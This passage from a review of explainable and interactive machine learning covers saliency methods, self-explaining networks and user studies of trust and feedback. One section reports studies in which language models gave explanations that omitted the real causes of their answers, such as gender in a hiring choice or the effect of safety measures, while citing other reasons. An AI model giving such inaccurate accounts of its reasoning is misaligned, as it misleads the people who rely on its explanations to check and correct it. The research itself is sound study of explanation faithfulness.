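The heatmaps showed that the network used leaf tissue to classify healthy samples but agar to classify infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers then found that the agar reflected light differently in the two groups. A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification. The researchers turned this judgement into a mask for every image and retrained the network with a version of Ross's penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer.

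They had no test images without the confounder, so they replaced the background of the existing ones with an average colour spectrum:

| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

This is better evidence than a cleaner heatmap. The uncorrected network fell to chance with one of the replacements, so GradCAM had identified a real dependence. The corrected network still lost 8 to 13 points, either because it may still have used the agar a little or because the altered images may have been too unfamiliar.

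The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. The researchers tried several settings but couldn't make the colour network ignore the background completely. They suggest that healthy and diseased tissue differ mostly outside the visible wavelengths, so the colour network would have less useful information to use in place of the agar.

The study didn't compare GradCAM with LIME on the leaves, so it doesn't show which is more faithful. It also didn't run the interactive loop round by round, because the physiologist gave a single judgement for all the images. Schramowski and colleagues state that their method assumes faithful explanations.

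### What a gradient can miss

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, and the theorems on informativeness showed that it needn't constrain the predictor's behaviour farther from that input. Suppose an image classifier's output is the sum of the brightness of two patches, capped at 1, and each patch has a brightness of 0.8. A slight change to either patch leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero, even though blacking out both patches would lower the output to 0. If LIME replaced patches with black and weighted all samples equally, it would give each patch +0.5, so its wider neighbourhood is an advantage here.

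GradCAM adds a further approximation by averaging each channel's slopes across positions. If a channel raises the score at one position and lowers it equally at another, its average slope is zero and it disappears from the heatmap, even though the output depends on it at both positions. GradCAM also sets negative totals to zero, which hides regions that count against the label. LIME's image display hides such regions by default too.

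Deterministic explanation methods can also disagree with one another. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) note in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* that explanations of image classifiers often vary when the input, the model or the explanation method changes. Rerunning a gradient method can't reveal this variation.

### Randomising the weights

Some heatmaps barely depend on the network they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and recomputing the heatmap after each step. A heatmap that describes the network should change as the network loses its ability to classify.

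Plain gradients changed, but Guided Backprop, which blocks negative gradients during backpropagation, produced much the same picture throughout, as did Guided GradCAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors. Guided GradCAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a GradCAM map, so its failure isn't evidence against GradCAM used on its own.

An edge detector would be particularly misleading in an interactive loop. A wolf has many sharp edges and smooth snow has few, so the heatmap would outline the wolf, and the user would approve it, even if the classifier used only the snow. If she learned about the snow some other way and corrected the classifier, the heatmap would look the same after retraining, so she couldn't tell from it whether the correction had worked.

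*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a companion test that keeps the training images but shuffles their labels. A network trained on shuffled labels has to memorise arbitrary answers, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network that learned the real task.

These tests can be hard to interpret. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran the weight test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that GradCAM's maps looked more alike before and after randomisation partly because they are coarse. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the task can confound the comparison, and constructs tasks on which Guided Backprop does as well as the plain gradient. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore pass on another.

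Passing the test is also weak evidence that a heatmap highlights the right region. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random heatmap would pass easily, because any change to the weights would produce a new heatmap. The test can still detect a method that ignores the network.

### Self-explaining networks

Instead of explaining a finished network, a developer can build one whose last step is a readable sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, propose predictors of the form

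$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, and $\theta_i(x)$ is that concept's weight. A concept can be an original feature or something the network learns, such as a type of pen stroke. A neural network computes the weights separately for each input, whereas a linear model uses the same weights for every input. The explanation consists of the concept values and weights, and the sum of their products is exactly the prediction.

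This form alone guarantees very little. Any black box $f$ fits it with a single concept that always equals 1 and a weight of $\theta_1(x)=f(x)$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a training penalty that is large when the weights change quickly:

$$\Bigl\lVert\nabla f(x)-\sum_i\theta_i(x)\nabla h_i(x)\Bigr\rVert=\Bigl\lVert\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla\theta_i(x)\Bigr\rVert$$

The two sides are equal by the product rule. If the weights stay constant near $x$, the penalty is zero and the network behaves like a linear model there.

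An exact sum can still mislead, as in this example with the review "not very good". Both networks below use the presence of each word as a concept, add an offset of 0.5 and give "very" a weight of zero. They return the same scores as the original predictor on all eight masked versions of the text.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "not" | −0.7 if "good" is present, otherwise 0 | always 0 |
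| Weight of "good" | always +0.4 | −0.3 if "not" is present, otherwise +0.4 |
| Explanation of "not very good" | "not" −0.7, "good" +0.4 | "not" 0, "good" −0.3 |
| Score | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Deleting "good" raises the score by 0.3, which agrees with Network B's explanation but contradicts Network A's. Deleting "not" raises it by 0.7, which agrees with Network A's explanation but contradicts Network B's. Both explanations correctly describe the final addition, but neither shows how one word changes the weight of the other.

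A network with a lower penalty can still have a misleading explanation. If a word's presence could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, both networks would have a penalty of 0.7 on this review. A network that divided the −0.7 equally between the two words would have a penalty of about 0.5, and its explanation would be −0.35 for "not" and +0.05 for "good". LIME with equal weights gives the same attributions, including the misleading positive sign for "good".

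The sum also makes one common test of faithfulness too easy to pass. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest removing a concept by setting its weight to zero and checking how the prediction changes. In a plain sum, the change always equals the concept's contribution. For Network A, removing "good" this way gives a score of −0.2, but deleting the word from the text gives 0.5.

The networks in their experiments lost little accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On data about reoffending, a self-explaining network reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. Its explanations were much more robust to small changes in the input than those of LIME or SHAP. However, LIME and SHAP had only 100 samples per explanation, so sampling error probably accounts for part of their poor results.

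### Teso's proposal for active learning

Stefano Teso's *Toward Faithful Explanatory Active Learning with Self-explainable Neural Nets* (*3rd International Tutorial & Workshop on Interactive Adaptive Learning*, 2019) proposes using self-explaining networks in the interactive loop. These networks produce an explanation with each prediction, so there is no surrogate to fit. Training can also act directly on the weights shown to the user, which CAIPI's added examples can't do.

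According to Teso and colleagues, the 2019 proposal includes a ranking loss designed for corrections that are partial and possibly suboptimal. A ranking loss asks only that some components matter more than others, without specifying by how much. A typical one is

$$\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in I}\max\bigl(0,\;m+|\theta_j(x)|-|\theta_i(x)|\bigr)$$

where $R$ contains the components the user marked as relevant, $I$ contains those she marked as irrelevant, and $m$ is the margin by which the former should lead. Components she didn't mark don't appear in the sum, so she needn't judge everything on the screen.

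This tolerance can leave the model relying on a confounder. Suppose a husky classifier gives snow a weight of 0.8 and ears a weight of 0.5, and the user marks ears as relevant and snow as irrelevant. With a margin of 0.1, raising the weight of ears to 0.9 brings the loss to zero while the weight of snow stays at 0.8. Ross's penalty would keep reducing the network's reliance on snow.

Any loss that acts on the displayed weights can also fail to stop the network from using a rejected word, because each weight can depend on the whole input. If a user rejects "good" in "not very good", the network can set that word's weight to zero and give "not" a weight of −0.3 whenever "good" is present. The explanation then matches the correction, but the score is still 0.2 and still depends on "good". The stability penalty discourages this solution but does not rule it out.

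Teso's program *CALIMOCHO* implements the method. Its documentation calls the experiments preliminary, and they use only the synthetic colours task. That task has two workable rules and a known set of irrelevant pixels, so it can't show how well the method works when real users make mistakes or a concept's meaning is unclear.

### Correcting concepts

A user can misunderstand the concepts in a self-explaining network even when the weights on them are exact. If the network learns its own concepts, someone has to work out what each one means. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show users the training examples that activate a concept most strongly, and admit that giving concepts a human meaning is "more subjective" than their other requirements. In their digit classifier, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in sevens. A user could as reasonably have interpreted it as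 "looks like a seven", which would lead to a different correction.

Heatmaps are also ambiguous. Teso and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car. The prediction might depend on the object being a car, a sports car or red. A user who objects only to the model's use of colour can't express this by marking pixels, because the same pixels show the car.

Concept-level correction lets a user reject one concept in an explanation and keep another, for example rejecting "red" and keeping "car". In a method that Stammer and others published in 2021, which Teso and colleagues list as RRC, the user corrects the attributions of concepts, and training adds a loss term to enforce the corrections.

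This answers the objection only if the concept called "red" responds to redness. Suppose every car in the training data is on a road, and the "car" concept actually responds to tarmac. The examples that activate it most strongly all contain both cars and tarmac, so they look right to the user. She approves the use of "car", and the predictor keeps relying on tarmac. To find the confounder, she would have to test the concept itself, for example with a picture of an empty road. A program could then correct the concept by training it on labelled examples of cars and empty roads, but someone would have to supply them.

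### Explanations that directly underlie predictions

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, avoid learned concepts. They call an explanation aligned if the model produces it before the prediction and then combines it with understandable features in one simple step. Gradients are not aligned because they are computed after the prediction. Self-explaining networks with learned concepts may not be aligned either, because the features are ambiguous. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that if the concepts were unambiguous, there would be little need for weights that vary with the input.

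Their alternative, called a PiNet, has the form

$$y=a+\sum_d\pi_d(x)\,z_d$$

where the developer chooses the features $z_d$, such as the original pixels, and a neural network computes their coefficients $\pi_d(x)$. The model in effect looks at the image twice, once to choose the coefficients and once to apply them. The researchers report that PiNets matched GradCAM at detecting the relevant pixels in image classification without losing predictive accuracy. Training on even a few images with the correct regions marked improved the explanations further.

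Networks A and B also have this form, with word presence as the features. Both are aligned, yet their explanations of the same behaviour conflict. Alignment therefore guarantees only that the explanation describes the last step. A user who wants to correct a dependence also needs to know what determined the coefficients.

Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that alignment isn't enough and add three requirements: an explanation should pick out relevant features, not depend heavily on context, and contain enough information to recover the prediction. One of their examples is a photograph of a cat and a litter box. Suppose a PiNet gives the cat's pixels a total contribution of 2 when a litter box is present and 0.5 when it isn't. The heatmap shows only the cat, although most of the score depends on the box. Multiplying the image by the heatmap and feeding the result back into the model would reveal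 this, because the box would be gone and the score would drop. This is a form of deletion test, and it has the same problem that altered images can be unlike the model's training data.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can give an answer and a reason for it in the same reply. Both may vary between runs because the model generates text partly at random. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the reason reflects what determined the answer.

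In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in at least 83% of cases and age in at least 62%, but never gender.

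To test this more generally, they used another language model to identify the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed. They measured how much each change affected the distribution of answers, and how often the explanations implied that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. On a set of questions about social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. The models also made misleading claims about which evidence had affected their answers to medical questions.

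Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Most cases described patients, employees or customers, and the two cases in a pair differed in no more than two features. Five observer models saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when they also read the model's explanation. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

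But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Explanations can help observers on average and still omit gender, if most pairs of cases don't differ in gender or the model's answer rarely depends on it. Mayne and colleagues found that changing a person's sex or race in their income task didn't make misleading explanations more common, while changing education made them about 1.4 times as common. They think misleading explanations arise mostly because models have trouble describing how they use complicated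 features, not because they tend to hide bias. That seems plausible for predicting incomes, but the dilemma and the nursing example show it can't be assumed for every task.

An average gain is less useful to someone correcting a model than a test of the particular reason she cares about. If she suspects a gender bias that the explanation never mentions, she can swap the genders and ask again. With 100 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the 44-point shift in the nursing example is easy to detect. For a 5-point bias to be twice the standard error, she would need about 800 answers to each version.

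## How explanations and requests for corrections affect trust and feedback

Someone who corrects a model item by item can't run hundreds of queries to test every suspicion. So she reads the explanation, decides whether the reasons look right, and either makes a correction or moves on. Her trust in the model affects when she stops checking it, and the quality of her corrections limits what it can learn.

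### The CAIPI questionnaire

Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a program learn to classify black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if its two top corners are white. They saw three sessions of five rounds, all with the same images, labels and predictions. In each session, the predictions were wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two.

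The sessions differed only in their explanations. The first session had none. The second highlighted two pixels in each image, and from the fourth round on these were the top corners. In the third, the highlighted pixels never settled on the corners. The table shows the share of students who answered "yes" to each question.

| Question | No explanations | Explanations converge on the rule | Explanations don't converge |
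|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

For the question about the rule, these percentages represent 6, 11 and 2 students. The rise from 6 to 11 could be chance. Even if nobody changed their mind in the other direction, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.06, the probability of a change this one-sided if explanations made no difference. The fall from 11 to 2 is more convincing, with a p-value of at most about 0.02. Teso and Kersting don't mention varying the order of the sessions, so the good explanations in the second session may have made the third look worse.

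The researchers conclude that explanations affect trust appropriately, but they staged the explanations themselves. The students' distrust in the third session was reasonable only if the highlighted pixels were the ones the system used. A system that had learned the rule perfectly could produce the same screens if a noisy explainer highlighted the wrong pixels.

Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to have learned a rule or not, and a system that hasn't learned it gets a bad-looking explanation 90% of the time. If the explainer makes a system that has learned the rule look bad only 5% of the time, one bad-looking explanation should raise her probability that the system hasn't learned it from 50% to 95%. If the explainer does so 45% of the time, the probability should rise only to 67%, but she can't tell from the screen which explainer she has.

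In their answers to the last question, students who saw bad explanations were the least interested in testing the system on more images, although such a test could have shown them that its predictions were accurate. An unreliable explainer might therefore turn users against a good predictor and also discourage them from finding out that it is good.

### Explanation fidelity and trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the explanations and the classifier separately. They recruited 327 people online, of whom 286 gave valid answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing a classifier's predictions. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The 3% classifier was a copy of the 97% one, but trained on reversed labels.

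Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. For the faithful explanations, the researchers selected words using the 76% classifier's own coefficients. For the other two classifiers, they used L2X, a post-hoc program that selects the words most informative about the prediction. For the unfaithful explanations, they picked words at random. As a check, they gave each classifier only the highlighted words. Each classifier repeated its original label at least 97% of the time with the faithful words, and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones.

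In each cell below, the first number is the average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire. The second is the share of opportunities in which people changed a correct answer to match a wrong prediction.

| Classifier accuracy | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 / 36% | 2.7 / 17% | 3.0 / 6% |
| 76% | 2.6 / 12% | 2.2 / 13% | 2.6 / 11% |
| 3% | 1.9 / 7% | 2.0 / 7% | 2.0 / 9% |

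The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, and explanations never raised reported trust. Their fidelity made a clear difference only for the classifier with 76% accuracy, where explanations made of random words lowered trust by 0.4 points, about 0.8 standard deviations. This classifier is probably the closest case to an interactive loop, since a predictor still in training makes frequent mistakes.

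With the 97% classifier, people reported the same trust whether the explanations showed faithful or random words, but they followed the classifier's mistakes most often when the words were faithful. Faithful explanations may therefore increase reliance even where the prediction is wrong. The evidence is thin, because this classifier usually made only one mistake in 15 tweets and each condition had about 32 people, so the 36% represents at most about 11 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

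Random words are usually implausible as well as unfaithful, so people may have distrusted the 76% classifier because its explanations looked like nonsense. The 2025 survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a related experiment in which meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge a system's performance. Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept explanations that look sensible but aren't faithful. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that misleading explanations can raise people's trust in an untrustworthy model.

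Explanations can also change what users believe about the task. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that people shown real LIME explanations began to weigh information more similarly to the weights in those explanations. Their beliefs about which information was relevant changed unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. This is a particular problem for explanatory interactive learning, because the system relies on the user to know which components should matter. If an unfaithful explanation leads her to believe that an irrelevant component matters, she won't reject that component.

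Users may overestimate how well they understand a model. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed SHAP-based explanations to 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. A user who ends a session because she feels she understands the model may therefore be stopping too early.

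### How correcting a system affects trust in it

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports that people trusted a system less when they could correct it. The researchers showed 153 crowd workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that a face detector had supposedly drawn. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 photographs.

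One group only said whether each result was right. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed that the detector learned from these corrections between rounds. In both groups, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected the boxes trusted the detector less ($\eta^2_G=0.049$) and thought it less accurate ($\eta^2_G=0.035$). Generalised eta squared, $\eta^2_G$, is roughly the share of the variation associated with the difference between groups. The effect on trust, equivalent to about 0.45 standard deviations, didn't depend on whether the detector improved, although people noticed the changes in accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting an error makes it more memorable than a correct result.

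The people who corrected boxes were also the only ones who believed that the detector was learning, and the only ones who had to wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated these factors in a first experiment. Some people corrected boxes without believing that the detector learned, and others believed it learned from their right-or-wrong answers alone.

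The second and third experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A real Naive Bayes classifier labelled each passage and listed the five words that had contributed most, so these explanations came from the model itself. The researchers had reversed the weights of three computing words, including "hardware", to give the classifier a fault. Participants either gave no feedback, corrected the label and rated the words, or also edited the list of words. The third experiment repeated the second with students and a varied order of passages.

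| | 2020 study | 2026, first | 2026, second | 2026, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| What people could correct | face boxes | face boxes | labels and words | labels and words |
| Effect of correcting on trust | lower, $\eta^2_G=0.049$ | not significant | not significant (p = 0.43) | not significant (p = 0.23) |
| Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | lower, $\eta^2_G=0.035$ | not significant (p = 0.050) | not significant (p = 0.39) | not significant (p = 0.42) |
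| Estimated accuracy over the rounds | followed the real changes | fell, $\eta^2_G=0.022$ | rose, $\eta^2_G=0.166$ | rose, $\eta^2_G=0.045$ |

According to the 2026 paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust where there was an objectively correct answer, but not where the feedback involved opinion. The paper's first experiment doesn't support the claim about trust, because the only significant effect of correcting boxes was that people thought the detector had become worse ($\eta^2_G=0.037$). The evidence for lower trust therefore comes from the 2020 study.

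The first experiment doesn't refute the earlier result either. With 107 people, it would miss an effect on trust as large as the one found in 2020 about a third of the time. It also reused the 2020 data for two of its four conditions, so it isn't an independent replication.

The contrast between objective and subjective feedback is plausible but untested. Honeycutt and colleagues note that they never varied subjectivity within one task. The face and text experiments also differed in material, length, and whether people saw explanations, since a box around a face is more a part of the detector's answer than a reason for it.

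The changes over time may matter more for an interactive loop. In all three 2026 experiments, the system was right 80% of the time in every round and never learned. People who read its word lists came to think it was more accurate, whether or not they gave feedback, and in the third experiment they also rated the words as more relevant by the end. A user in a real loop could easily think her corrections had improved a model when she had only become more familiar with it.

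A program could counter this by showing the user what her feedback changed, although the clearest display may not be the most useful. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) compared ways of showing people how their feedback had changed an agent that played on a board. People who saw the same board they had commented on agreed most that the explanations showed the effect of their feedback (5.06, against 4.55 and 4.47 for two other displays). But people were most willing to let the agent act for them after seeing a display that emphasised contrasts, and that group's final agents also scored highest.

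### Anchoring and workload with a live model

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) asked 36 crowd workers to judge from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. A logistic regression model selected the cases it was least certain about and was retrained after every answer. Twelve workers only gave labels, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with an explanation.

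The explanation was a bar chart showing the model's starting value and the five features with the largest contributions. Each contribution was the feature's value multiplied by its coefficient, so the bars were exact and would have been the same on a rerun. Each participant answered 20 queries from an early model and 20 from a late model. The early model had two labelled examples and was 50% to 55% accurate, while the late model had learned from 200 correct labels.

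| | Labels only | Prediction shown | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: answers that agreed with it | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: correct answers | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model: accuracy after 20 answers | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model: answers that agreed with it | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: correct answers | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
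| Late model: accuracy after 20 answers | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

People who saw explanations agreed with the model most, which suggests anchoring, a pull towards the model's judgement. The effect depended on how well people knew the task. Adding an explanation to the prediction made people who had done well in practice trials more accurate at labelling, and those who had done badly less accurate (p = 0.03 for the difference). The weaker participants also accepted more wrong predictions (p = 0.05). Each condition had only twelve people, so these results could easily change in a larger study. The explanations had no significant effect on the accuracy of the trained models.

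These explanations were exact, so unfaithfulness can't have caused the anchoring. People who don't know which features should matter have little basis for objecting to a list of them, however accurate it is.

Exact explanations helped people adjust their trust to the model. People who saw them rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late model at 2.99. The label-only group rated their trust in the early model at 3.14, although the model had started out little better than guessing. But explanations also made the task more demanding. For the early model, the average workload rating was 3.00 with explanations and 2.08 with labels only. For the late model, the ratings were 3.14 and 2.25. The increase was statistically significant only among people with some knowledge of AI, who may have examined the explanations more carefully.

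Ghai and colleagues also collected comments on the explanations, though the model didn't learn from them. People wrote 258 comments in 480 trials, and 45% of the comments had no usable feedback. The most common request, in 81 comments, was to adjust a weight, for example by making marital status count for less. In another 28, people asked to remove a feature, reverse its direction or add one. They could not have made most of these requests through CAIPI's corrections, which can only mark a component as irrelevant.

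Only one participant asked for a feature that wasn't displayed. This supports the concern that users won't correct what an explanation omits, even when they can write anything they like.

An exact explanation can still lead to a mistaken objection. One person complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", but had apparently overlooked the bar for the starting value, which pointed strongly the other way. LIME's usual display omits the corresponding number, the intercept, so its users couldn't find this reason even if they looked for it.

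Participants also rated each explanation, and gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was correct. When they rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was in fact correct (p = 0.10). A high rating for the explanation of a rejected prediction might therefore be a sign that the user's new label is wrong. CAIPI would miss this signal because it collects feedback on the explanation only when the user accepts the label.

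### Early errors and the order of items

An interactive learner usually makes most of its mistakes at the start, so users' first impressions could affect the rest of the session. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, varied whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. According to the summary in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw strengths first relied on the system too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the system.

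Pesenti and colleagues tested whether this also happens when people correct explanations. In their first experiment, 359 participants each saw 40 heavily blurred photographs of faces. A box on each photograph supposedly showed which part a classifier had used, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no classifier; the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, 60% of them correctly. One group saw most of the errors in the first half of the session, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them spread evenly.

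| | Errors mostly early | Errors spread evenly | Errors mostly late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the participant's box and the face | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes on difficult photographs | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The only clear order effect was that people who saw many errors early placed their own box slightly further from the classifier's when the photograph was difficult and the classifier's box was wrong. They reported no less trust than the others, so they were probably unaware of the difference. Agreement with wrong boxes was low in every group, averaging 0.18 over all photographs. Even perfect corrections would have averaged 0.125, because half of the wrong boxes already covered a quarter of the face.

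In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs and believed that the classifier had learned in between. The boxes in the first session were 40%, 60% or 80% correct, depending on the group, and everyone saw the same second session. The quality of corrections in the second session averaged 0.78 in all three groups, and neither agreement nor trust differed significantly between them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. CAIPI retrains after every answer, so its users have no clear point at which the old model ends and a new one begins.

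Difficulty had a much larger effect than order. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 0.88 of the face on easy photographs but only 0.62 on difficult ones. People also made correct explanations worse. When the box was already in the right place, their final box overlapped it by 0.92 on easy photographs and 0.67 on difficult ones.

This could be a problem for active learning, which selects items that are hard for the model and may be hard for people too. In Ghai and colleagues' study, the label-only group answered 66.7% of the early model's queries correctly but only 54.2% of the late model's. Feedback quality may therefore fall as a session goes on, even if the order of correct and incorrect explanations hardly matters.

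### Why the studies disagree

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared different groups. The 2020 study of face boxes compared people who corrected the detector with people who didn't. Pesenti and colleagues let everyone correct, so their experiments couldn't show whether correcting lowers trust. Both studies tested whether trust depends on a model getting better or worse between sessions, and neither found a significant effect.

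The findings on first impressions conflict more substantially, but the tasks gave people different roles. As Pesenti and colleagues point out, participants in the 2021 anchoring study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system's output. People who choose what to inspect can avoid evidence against their first impression, while those who must respond to every item keep seeing new evidence.

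The tasks also differed in how much people needed the system. Anyone who can see a face can draw a box around it without the detector. Pesenti and colleagues blurred their photographs to make the answer less obvious, and the order effect on agreement appeared only on the difficult photographs. People who can't easily judge the answer themselves, such as weaker participants in the income task, have more reason to follow the model and so are more susceptible to bias. Good corrections of face boxes are therefore weak evidence that people would be equally good at deciding which words or table columns a classifier should ignore.

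All of these corrections also differ from corrections of a LIME explanation. In the box studies, the researchers decided what the system's output or explanation was, so a misplaced box was a fault by definition. With LIME, a user may reject a word that the predictor never used, and measuring overlap with a face or agreement with the correct label would not reveal this.

### A missing experiment

No study appears to have varied faithfulness or rerun stability while people corrected a model that really learned from them. The closest experiments each lack part of the design:

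| Study | Source of the explanations | Could people correct the system? | Did it really learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teso and Kersting | staged | no | no |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | model coefficients, L2X or random words | no | no |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | none, only staged boxes | yes | no |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2026, text experiments | the classifier's own word weights | yes | no |
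| Ghai and colleagues | the model's exact coefficients | labels, with comments the model ignored | yes, from labels |
| Pesenti and colleagues | staged | yes | no |

EluciDebug's users corrected a model that changed in response, but the system showed only accurate explanations. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) comes close to the question of stability. It compared explanations that show the uncertainty in attributions with ones that suppress it, and measured trust and decision quality, but its participants weren't correcting a live model.

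The income task would be a good starting point for the missing experiment because the researchers know the logistic regression's exact coefficients. They could show one group the true contributions and another group contributions with added noise, like those LIME produces from too few copies. A third group could see a stable but false list that looks as sensible as the true one. This would separate the effect of faithfulness from that of plausibility, which random words can't do. The program would then have to retrain on the corrections as well as the labels.

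Besides trust, the researchers would need to record how often people rejected a feature that the model really used, and whether the retrained model became more accurate on data without the confounder. They would need about 80 people in each group, compared with Ghai and colleagues' 12, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one in the 2020 face study.
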